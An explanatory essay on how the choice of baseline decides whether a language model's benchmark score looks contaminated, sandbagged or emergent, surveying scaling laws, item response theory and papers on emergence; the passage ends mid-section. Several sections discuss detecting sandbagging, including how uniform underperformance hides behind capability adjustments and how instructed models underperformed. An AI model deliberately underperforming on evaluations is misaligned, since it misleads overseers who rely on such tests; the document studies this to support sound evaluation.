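# How the choice of baseline decides which AI model performance looks suspicious

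## How an expected score is set and when a gap from it counts as suspicious

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A language model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the best-known benchmarks, GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced another, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 100 test questions in each.

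A baseline is the rule or comparison used to work out what score a particular model should have got. Someone who wants to know whether a model's 62% on MMLU is suspicious needs that expected score. A score of 62% would beat unspecialised people recruited online (34.5%) and fall well short of the MMLU paper's estimate for experts (89.8%), but neither comparison shows what this model should have scored.

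A score well above the baseline raises the suspicion of contamination, where a model's score is inflated because it learned the test questions or close relatives of them during training. A score well below the baseline raises the suspicion of sandbagging, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as "the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations". The paper points out that safety rules which rely on capability tests would then underestimate what models can do. Results can also look suspicious when larger models suddenly do much better than the results of smaller ones predicted, which researchers call an emergent jump, or when a developer's models start to improve faster than they used to.

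### From a score to a flag

The procedure behind all of these suspicions is roughly the same:

1. Choose a reference class, the set of models (or of past results) that will stand for normal performance.
2. Choose the covariates, the properties of a model that the expected score should take into account. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model, is a common one. Release date is another. Call them $x$.
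3. Fit a rule $f(x)$ to the reference class, so that it turns a model's covariates into an expected score.
4. Subtract the expected score from the observed score $y$. The difference, $r = y - f(x)$, is the residual. Divide it by the spread $s$, the standard deviation of the residuals in the reference class.
5. Flag the model if $r/s$ lies beyond a threshold.

If the residuals of ordinary models follow a bell curve, a threshold of two spreads from zero in either direction wrongly flags about 5% of those models. This share is the false-positive rate. An evaluator who doubts the bell curve can instead set the threshold at a percentile of the reference class. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which checks whether a model's pattern of answers to safety questions fits its overall level, sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of 171 ordinary models, for a false-positive rate of 10%.

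The spread is also an estimate, so it needs as much scrutiny as the expected score. With eighty reference models, a residual of 2.4 spreads is well above the 5% threshold of about 2.0. With eight, the uncertainty in their average reduces the 2.4 to about 2.3, and the uncertainty in the spread raises the threshold to about 2.4, so the residual is no longer flagged.

Even the size of the comparison group can change whether a result looks suspicious. *Excess Separability* (2026) tests for contamination with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and compares the probe's success with a control. If the analyst reports only how far the probe beats the control, the false-positive rate depends on the control's size. The paper corrects for this by using a placebo baseline of the same size as the real comparison and measuring separately, for each model, what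 a clean result looks like.

### Scaling laws and item response theory

When the covariate is compute, $f$ is usually a scaling law: a fitted formula that predicts a model's score, or its loss (its error at predicting text), from its size, its data or its training compute. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the idea to papers by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. In the simplest version, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by a constant proportion. Benchmark scores have a ceiling, though, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used an S-shaped curve instead:

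$$\text{score} = y_0 + L\,\sigma(\alpha + \beta \log_{10} C), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $y_0$ is the floor, $L$ is the rise from floor to ceiling, $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is, and $\alpha$ sets where along the compute axis it happens. At $10^{24}$ operations, the curves fitted to thousands of models give expected scores of 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition maths problems.

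Zhang and colleagues fitted the 98th percentile of reference models' scores rather than the average, so only about one reference model in fifty exceeds the curve. This is convenient for detecting contamination, because the curve serves as both baseline and threshold. But it would be a very poor expected score for detecting sandbagging, since nearly every ordinary model falls below it.

The covariate can also be a score on another test. Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination on AIME 2025, a competition maths exam released in February 2025, by predicting each model's score from its score on MATH-500, an older set of maths problems. They then estimated whether models released after the exam did better than predicted. For 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, the shift was positive but had a p-value of 0.15, so chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about 15% of the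 time. They found no clear evidence of inflation but could not rule out a modest amount. MATH-500 was older than every model in the sample, so any leak of its questions could have raised the predictions for all of them. The comparison can therefore detect only inflation specific to AIME.

That regression used both scores on the logit scale, which converts a share $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, because equal gaps in percentage points need not mean equal gaps in ability. On the logit scale, going from 50% to 62% is the same distance as going from 90% to about 94%. An evaluator who applies one spread in raw points across the whole range will be too quick to flag models in the middle and too slow to flag those near the top. The logit scale is also a convention. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a zero seldom means complete incapability, a perfect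 score seldom means mastery, and in between, a small step in score can be a large step in ability or the reverse. It finds that other curves can fit benchmark data about as well as the logistic one, and they would space the models differently.

Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, goes down to single questions. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together, from the full table of who got what right. In the two-parameter logistic version, the probability that model $i$ answers question $q$ correctly is

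$$p_{i,q} = \sigma\big(a_q(\theta_i - b_q)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_q$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_q$ is its sharpness, or how quickly the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general capability, applies the same curve to whole benchmarks.) A model exactly as able as the question is difficult has a 50% chance.

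This gives every answer an expected result and therefore a residual. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the residual by dividing the difference between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the spread expected from chance. As an invented example, suppose a question of sharpness 1 lies three units above a model's ability. The model then has about a 5% chance of success, and a right answer produces a residual of about 4.5. A right answer to a question three units below its ability would produce a residual of about 0.2. One surprising success is weak evidence, since weak models occasionally get hard questions right, but a cluster of them on one benchmark would be harder to dismiss. *DualEval* treats such answers only as candidates for contamination, leakage or faulty data.

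They also tested the method on contamination they had planted themselves, by changing some fails to passes in the results of 18 models. When they fitted model abilities and question difficulties on the clean data first, the residuals ranked a doctored answer above an untouched one more than 99.5% of the time. Detection got worse when they refitted on the doctored data, because the false passes raised the models' estimated abilities and lowered the questions' estimated difficulty. The data used to set expected scores should therefore exclude suspect results where possible. The 99.5% figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, since the doctored marks came from weak models on hard questions, where an unexpected pass is easiest to detect.

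### One score and three verdicts

In an invented example, a new model scores 62% on a benchmark, and three evaluators each build a reasonable baseline. All three flag any score more than two spreads from the expected score.

| Baseline | Expected score | Spread | Residual | Residual in spreads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of equal training compute | 50% | 5 | +12 | +2.4 | too high |
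| Models of equal general capability | 61% | 4 | +1 | +0.25 | ordinary |
| The trend of the model's own family | 74% | 5 | −12 | −2.4 | too low |

Neither evaluator has made an arithmetic mistake, but the one using the compute baseline starts to look for leaked test questions, while the one using the family baseline starts to wonder about sandbagging.

All three rows can be true at once without any misconduct. Suppose the developer has unusually good training data. Its models then routinely beat others of equal compute, and the family trend of 74% is already 24 points above the compute baseline. Suppose also that the latest release is disappointing on every benchmark. It then falls short of its predecessors, still beats models of equal compute, and does about as well on this benchmark as on the others.

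The table is equally consistent with contamination. The earlier models in the family may have seen the test questions, while the new one had not. In that case, the 74% is contaminated, and the model that appears to be sandbagging is the first in the family with an uncontaminated score.

### Which models count as similar

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn discussed in 1866. A single case belongs to many classes, the frequency of an outcome differs from class to class, and the data do not determine which class is the right one. People usually treated this as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main interpretations of probability either face versions of the same problem or avoid it only by being too uninformative to guide reasoning. He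 proposed that an event has a probability only given some condition. He conceded that this leaves a practical problem, because someone who has to act must still decide which condition to use.

The first half of that view, applied to benchmarks, resolves the apparent contradiction in the table. The 62% is high given the model's compute and low given its family, and both statements are true. The second half causes trouble because the evaluator has to decide whether to open an investigation.

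Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. Ten of the attendees were former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if one treats him as an attendee, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian, and there are no data on other Canadian former scouts because he is the only one. (Read strictly, the head counts give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers where there were only ten, so the one man in both groups must have paid. Slightly different numbers would restore the puzzle.)

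The narrowest reference class has too little data, because the only model with the same compute, family, release date and training recipe as the suspect is the suspect itself. Yet a wide class mixes models that differ in ways that affect their scores. According to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), each model family has its own coefficients in a compute scaling law, and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* warns that overlooking differences between families can make predictions worse. Release dates matter at least as much on some tests. For models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Zhang and colleagues put the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems at 3% when their data begin in 2022 and 94% when they end in 2026. A reference class from too early a year would therefore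 make almost any recent model of that size look suspicious.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about making many predictions at once. If two prediction rules disagree substantially about a large group of cases, that group is itself a reference class, and its outcomes will be evidence against at least one of the rules, which the analyst can then correct. So two rules cannot stay equally well supported while they disagree about a large share of cases. An evaluator could apply this to the compute baseline and the family baseline by collecting the past models on which they disagreed and checking which baseline came closer. That seems well worth doing, but it helps less here than in, say, medicine, because there are only hundreds or thousands of models, compared with millions of patients, and the dispute is usually about one model. Roth and Tolbert accept that their approach doesn't settle a single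 case. Past scores can also show only which baseline predicts scores better. The evaluator wants to know which models had seen the test, and hardly anyone has a record of that.

### When an adjustment removes the evidence

Adjusting for everything can backfire. If compute, date, family and general capability all go into $f(x)$, the residual is whatever none of them explains. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) explain in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that whether to adjust for a covariate depends on where it stands in the chain of causes.

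An expected score should be adjusted for any factor that affects both the suspected problem and the score. Training compute is plausibly one such factor. Larger training runs often take in more web text, including test questions, but they also improve scores for ordinary reasons. If an evaluator didn't adjust for compute, large models would look contaminated just because they are large.

A mediator is a variable that the suspected cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Adjusting for a mediator removes part or all of the effect one is trying to measure. Adjusting for general capability creates a similar problem when evaluators estimate it from other benchmarks. To continue the invented example, suppose a leak added ten points to the model's score on every benchmark, including the ones used to estimate capability. The model would have scored 52% against an expected 51% without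 the leak, and it scores 62% against an expected 61% with it. The residual is one point either way, so evaluators can't detect the contamination from it. Sandbagging is hidden in the same way when a model underperforms on every benchmark, because its capability estimate is also low and each low score looks normal.

Such an adjustment can shrink a real effect, but it can also exaggerate the effect or reverse its sign, as Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null*. In their simulation, education raises the risk of breast cancer through several routes and lowers it through one, because educated women smoke less. The total effect is an increase in risk of 2 percentage points, but after adjustment for smoking it appears to be 13. The same could happen with a benchmark. Suppose a developer trains a model heavily on maths problems. The training directly adds 8 points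 to its maths score, but also lowers the score by 3 points because it crowds out other skills and weakens general ability. The net gain is 5 points, but an analyst who adjusts for general ability reports 8.

Whether 8 is the wrong answer depends on the question. Cinelli and colleagues note that adjusting for a mediator can be appropriate when one wants only the effect that bypasses it. Someone who asks about contamination usually wants something similar, the part of the score that real skill doesn't explain. Adjusting for general capability is then sensible, as long as the capability estimate comes from tests that the leak did not affect.

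### A hundred tests

Suppose an evaluator checks 20 models on 5 benchmarks with a false-positive rate of 5%, and every model is clean. That makes 100 tests, and the expected number of flags is $100 \times 0.05 = 5$. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one flag is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. (They won't be quite independent, since a model that happens to do well on one maths benchmark tends to do well on the next. The expected number of false flags is still five, but they will tend to arrive in clumps.)

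If 2 of the 100 results are contaminated and the test flags both, the other 98 add about 5 false flags, so fewer than a third of the roughly 7 flags are correct.

The standard correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. Each test then has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and the threshold rises from about 2 spreads to about 3.5. At that threshold, the model that scored 62% is not flagged under any of the three baselines. However, this threshold will also miss most moderate contamination or sandbagging.

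Trying several baselines is also a form of multiple testing, and it is easier to overlook. An analyst who runs three independent baselines at 5% each and reports whichever one raises a flag has a false-positive rate of about 14%. Counting the models and benchmarks would not reveal this. Readers can see it only if the analyst lists the baselines that raised no flag, or names the baseline before seeing the score.

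### From a residual to a cause

A residual that survives all of this still only measures how far the score lies from the baseline. One informal proposal in online discussions of AI safety is to fit scaling laws across several benchmarks for every new architecture, and to conclude that a model is probably sandbagging if it breaks them. This needs only scores, but it can't establish why a model fell short of the curve. The developer may be behind its competitors in algorithms, in which case the shortfall is unintentional. The model may also have refused some of the questions, or given right answers in a format that the marking program did not recognise. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) treats distinguishing sandbagging from genuine incompetence as a separate statistical problem, and uses a series of test scores instead of one.

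High residuals are no easier to interpret. Leaked questions, better training data, or an underestimate of the model's compute could each produce one. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training recipe could raise the attainable score at a fixed level of compute, and on a plot of score against compute this would look just like contamination. These causes are hard to distinguish because a scaling law summarises past results. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a law may describe behaviour without supplying a complete causal mechanism. If nobody knows why the curve held, a departure from it does not show what changed.

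Chance is the one baseline for which the cause of a gap is much clearer. On 100 questions with four options each, blind guessing gives 25 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A test-taker who gets only 10 right is about 3.5 standard deviations below that. Ignorance can't explain such a score, because avoiding the right answer so consistently requires knowing it. Neuropsychologists have used this for decades to detect patients who feign memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried the idea on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the right ones. If the right answers are evenly distributed across positions, a model that always picks the second option scores 25%, the same as one that knows nothing.

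## Sudden jumps on BIG-Bench compared with the results of smaller models

Researchers can set an expected score for a large model by testing smaller models and extending the trend. On many tests in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, this method predicted scores that were far too low. The smaller models all scored no better than guessing, so the trend was flat, and then a larger model scored far above it.

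In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The reference class is the smaller models, the covariate is scale, and the expected score is chance, so the residual is how far the large model scores above chance.

They collected results from earlier work and plotted them against training compute. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute before either improved. Their list of jumps includes these:

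| Test | Model family | Parameters at the jump | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher, from DeepMind | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
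| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM, from Google | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how a flat trend can mislead people. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change because it was larger.

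The scale at which a jump happens also depends on the model family. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before its arithmetic improved. On 14 BIG-Bench tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance despite using less compute than GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion, which did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this.

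### How exact-match marking turns a gradual gain into a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the models had been improving steadily and that the scoring method had hidden the improvement.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits. Under exact-match marking, an answer earns a point only if every token is right. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

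$$P(\text{all right}) = P(\text{1st right}) \times P(\text{2nd right} \mid \text{1st right}) \times \dots \times P(L\text{th right} \mid \text{all earlier ones right}).$$

If each factor is about $p$, the product is about $p^L$. Schaeffer and colleagues got there by assuming that errors on different tokens are independent. They concede that this is false, but the resulting curves still look like the published ones. (Full independence is more than the formula needs. It is enough that a model which has been right so far has a chance of about $p$ of getting the next token right.)

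For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of mistakes from five to two but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the average from two to 0.5 and adds 49 points. Most of the progress therefore doesn't show on a graph of exact-match scores until late. The formula also fits the order in which GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped, with longer sums needing more than ten times the compute of shorter ones.

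Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with $p = 0.5$ gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right. It will score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time, and the test would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from exact match to token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer. Performance then improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept exact match but generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

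For other model families, they had only published results. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible jumps. In a separate list that Wei annotated by hand, more than 92% of the jumps occurred under two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point when the right option has the highest probability. How striking that is depends on how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics. If 90% of all its results came from them, a 92% share of the jumps would be unsurprising.

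They could analyze LaMDA further because its outputs were available. Its jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the options. They also deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. A network that classifies single handwritten characters steadily better as it grows seems to improve suddenly if it earns a point only for getting several in a row right.

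This is convincing for arithmetic, but less so for multiple choice. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so $L$ is 1 and $p^L$ is $p$. The grade on any one question still flips from 0 to 1 when the right option overtakes the others, but a benchmark averages over many questions. If they flip at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. The marking can produce a steep rise only if many questions flip at about the same size, and that would itself need explaining.

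Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match might disguise gradual gains, and had found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tests improved while the scores were still flat. But they objected that scores on many classification tests also jump, and that they could not predict from the improving loss at what scale the score would rise sharply. Someone who needs correct sums still has to know that scale, even if the number of wrong digits falls smoothly.

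Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that emergent jumps never happen, but they point out that BIG-Bench offers very many chances to find one by luck. At least 220 tests, about 40 metrics per test and about 10 model families make about 88,000 combinations, which the paper rounds up to a million.

### Pretraining loss in place of size

One can also keep the scoring method and change the covariate from training compute to pretraining loss, the loss from a model's main phase of training. Two models with equal training compute can differ in how well they have learned, because one developer spent the compute on more parameters and another on more data. Pretraining loss measures the learning more directly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots performance against pretraining loss.

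They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models used the same training corpus, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and architecture. The scores of large and small models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but on most of the tests they did not when plotted against compute.

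On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese translation.

A threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. Suppose that, for a fixed amount of data, loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $\ell_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $\ell_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. The loss then reaches a threshold $\eta$ at

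$$N = N_0\,(\eta - \ell_\infty)^{-1/\alpha},$$

and every smaller model scores at chance. A plot of score against size will show the flat stretch and the rise that Wei and colleagues described.

Du and colleagues then tested the argument that the jumps come from how answers are marked. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gives to the right option. This probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold.

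The Brier score was less clear-cut, because it improved before the threshold too. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. With four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first averages 1.5, and it would improve to 0.75 just by always giving each option 25%. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and by that rule the models made none before the threshold.

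They also reread the BIG-Bench curves that Schaeffer and colleagues presented as smooth. In their reading, only the largest model did better than random guessing on those tests, so the jump was still there. This reading depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score, and it is the weakest part of the reply.

I think the reply succeeds on MMLU and C-Eval. Changing the metric does not remove the threshold, and nothing in the flat part shows where it will be. GSM8K is different because Du and colleagues tried the smoother metrics only on the two exam benchmarks. A worked maths answer can go wrong in many places, so $p^L$ could explain much of the flat stretch there. The word "jump" also overstates what they found, since scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2.

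The threshold of 2.2 is also hard to apply to other models. Loss depends on the training corpus and the tokenizer, so Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses across models trained on different corpora. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises later evidence that loss tracks capability even when the architecture and the tokenizer change, as long as the training data stay the same. An evaluator comparing models from different companies can seldom assume that they were trained on the same data.

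### How often any trend fits

By 2025 the debate had shifted from jumps to whether scores follow a usable trend at all. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 (39%), scores closely followed a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. Fitting a straight line to each of the 46 tests would therefore leave large residuals on many of them, even if nothing were wrong with the models.

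The tasks outside the 39% may still be predictable. An S-shaped curve describes the sudden breakthroughs better than a line does, but extrapolating from the flat part of the curve is hard.

Lourie and colleagues also found a problem with using loss as a covariate. Comparing models with different training data requires measuring their loss on a common text, and the choice of text affects the result. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on another corpus, RedPajama. At equal loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, but at equal loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. The same C4 model would therefore look disappointing or impressive compared with the RedPajama models, depending on the text used to measure loss.

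Small changes in the test can matter as much. Performance on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean trend in one project but a curve that changed direction in another, which used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one project only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss. This evidence all comes from two projects, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make the trends more reliable.

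### The same model trained many times

Most scaling curves have one model at each size, but training involves chance. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the seed. Some seeds gave a smooth curve across sizes and others a sudden jump.

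In one of their tasks, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the 200 runs split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. The most common score jumped when successful runs began to outnumber failed ones, while the average score rose much more smoothly.

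The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any single token of the answer, so the scoring method did not create them. One change was abrupt even across all the runs. No two-layer model learned to handle the longer numbers, but some three-layer models did. Three layers was still well below the size at which a typical run succeeded.

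They found something similar on MMLU, where models have to know the answer and also give it in the required format. Training a large language model 80 times from scratch would cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reset its final layers at random and continued the training. With MMLU questions as 10% of the extra training data, the 80 versions of the model with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned the format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. At 20% or more, nearly all of the split was gone, and a model three times the size needed only the 10%. (Preparation for a test can thus change where a jump appears.)

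Dividing a residual by the standard deviation works poorly when runs of the same size split into high and low scores. Suppose 30% of runs at some size score 90% and the rest score 10%. The average is 34%, which no run comes near, and the standard deviation is about 37 points. A successful run is then only 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a threshold of two never flags one. But an evaluator who has seen only three or four runs, all of them failures, will estimate the standard deviation at a point or two and find the next success very surprising. Whether developers' largest models split in this way is unknown, because hardly anyone trains such a model twice.

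### Forecasts from models that score near zero

If every small model scores near zero, a curve fitted to their scores gives almost no information about how larger models will score. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) got around this by making the test easier in small steps. Two methods gave models part of a worked solution with the final answer removed, either its opening or a version with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped choose each token. The hint level $H$ measures the amount of help, and $H = 0$ is the original test.

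Scores rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that failed the original test almost completely. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so one formula could cover both:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $F$ is the flat score of models too weak to do the task, and $A$ and $B$ are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve. Compute and hints enter the same sum, so one unit of hint has the same effect as $\beta_2/\beta_1$ tenfold increases in compute. Small models with hints therefore cover the part of the curve that larger models will reach without them. To forecast a large model's score, one fits the formula to small models' scores at every hint level and then sets $H$ to zero.

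The main trial used Delphi, a series of openly available models with training compute from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. Models below $10^{22}$ operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, while the largest scored 25.9%. With a stronger model's help, the hinted formula predicted that score to within 3 points using only models with at most $10^{20}$ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models up to $10^{22}$ operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

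The median error fell from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several families of finished models on GSM8K, the AIME maths exams and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions. The ordinary curve also sometimes predicted scores that were too high. Based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. Hints reduced that error from 88 points to 3.

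They also tried to forecast scores from loss. They predicted each Delphi model's loss on the GSM8K solutions from its compute, and then its score from that loss. When they fitted this forecast to small models alone, it stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. The small models' loss was improving, but their scores couldn't be used to tell at what loss scores would start to rise. Adding stronger models from elsewhere supplied that information, but small errors in the predicted loss then became large errors in the predicted score, and a company training the world's strongest model would have no stronger models to add.

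A hint is useful for forecasting only if better models make more use of it. One control gave the model the right answer with probability $H$. A model that scores $a$ on its own then scores $H + (1-H)a$, so all models with $a = 0$ have identical curves, and the forecasts were useless. Letting a stronger model help choose the tokens also sometimes failed this requirement. In the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models did better than larger ones at some hint levels, because they favored particular tokens less strongly and the stronger model therefore had more influence on the choice.

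The number of seeds matters here as well. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several training runs at most compute levels, and 10.2 with one run at each level. The method also needs a test with worked solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope it will help safety teams foresee dangerous abilities, but they have not yet tried it on safety tests. All the models they forecast already existed, so the method has not yet predicted a jump before anyone has seen it.

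### Jumps that each baseline leaves unpredicted

| Baseline | Jumps it does not predict |
|---|---|
| Smaller models' accuracy, by compute | Any jump on a test where all the smaller models score at chance |
| Smaller models' results under smoother marking | The thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval, which remain when the measure is the probability of the right option |
| Models with higher pretraining loss | The rise on MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K once loss falls to about 2.2 |
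| Many training runs at each smaller size | The size at which the first runs succeed, and whether a particular run will be one of them |
| Smaller models' accuracy with hints | Jumps on tests without worked solutions, and on tests where hints do not help better models more |

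## Newer models compared with older models of the same training compute

If two models used the same training compute and the newer one scores 19 points higher on a maths test, its score will look suspiciously high compared with a scaling law fitted to older models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports an average gap of this size across dozens of models. The gap disappeared once every model received the same extra training before the test.

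### Learning the kind of question

Training a model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions can prepare it for MMLU without exposing it to any MMLU questions. The model learns to answer a list of four options with one letter, and to match that letter to the option it selects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and distinguish it from contamination. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

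Some developers openly prepare their models for benchmark-style tasks during pretraining. Alibaba included instruction data (example requests paired with good replies) in the pretraining of its Qwen models, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did this less obviously, by using benchmark scores to choose between mixtures of pretraining data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automated method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and selects the best matches for training. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, so a model can be prepared this way without training on the test itself.

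### Compute and date in one regression

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but no later tuning, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
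- $C$ is its training compute.
- $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, 25% on MMLU.
- $c_e$ is the point on the log-compute scale where scores begin to rise above chance.
- $\alpha$ is the gain in accuracy per unit of log compute beyond that point.
- $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest.
- $\theta$ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal compute.
- $\epsilon$ is noise.

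So $\theta$ is roughly the average residual that newer models would have against a baseline fitted to the older ones. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both estimates were statistically significant, even when the test grouped models by family instead of treating each as independent evidence.

They chose November 2023 because technical reports began to mention these training practices around then. The exact month matters little. A cutoff of September 2023 gives 7.4 and 15.8 points, and January 2024 gives 5.6 and 14.6.

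Date is only a proxy for preparation, and training language is about as good a proxy. Among the same 56 models, those trained on both English and Chinese beat those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. An analyst who started with language could have concluded that the bilingual models were the suspicious ones.

### Equal fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The adjustment has four steps:

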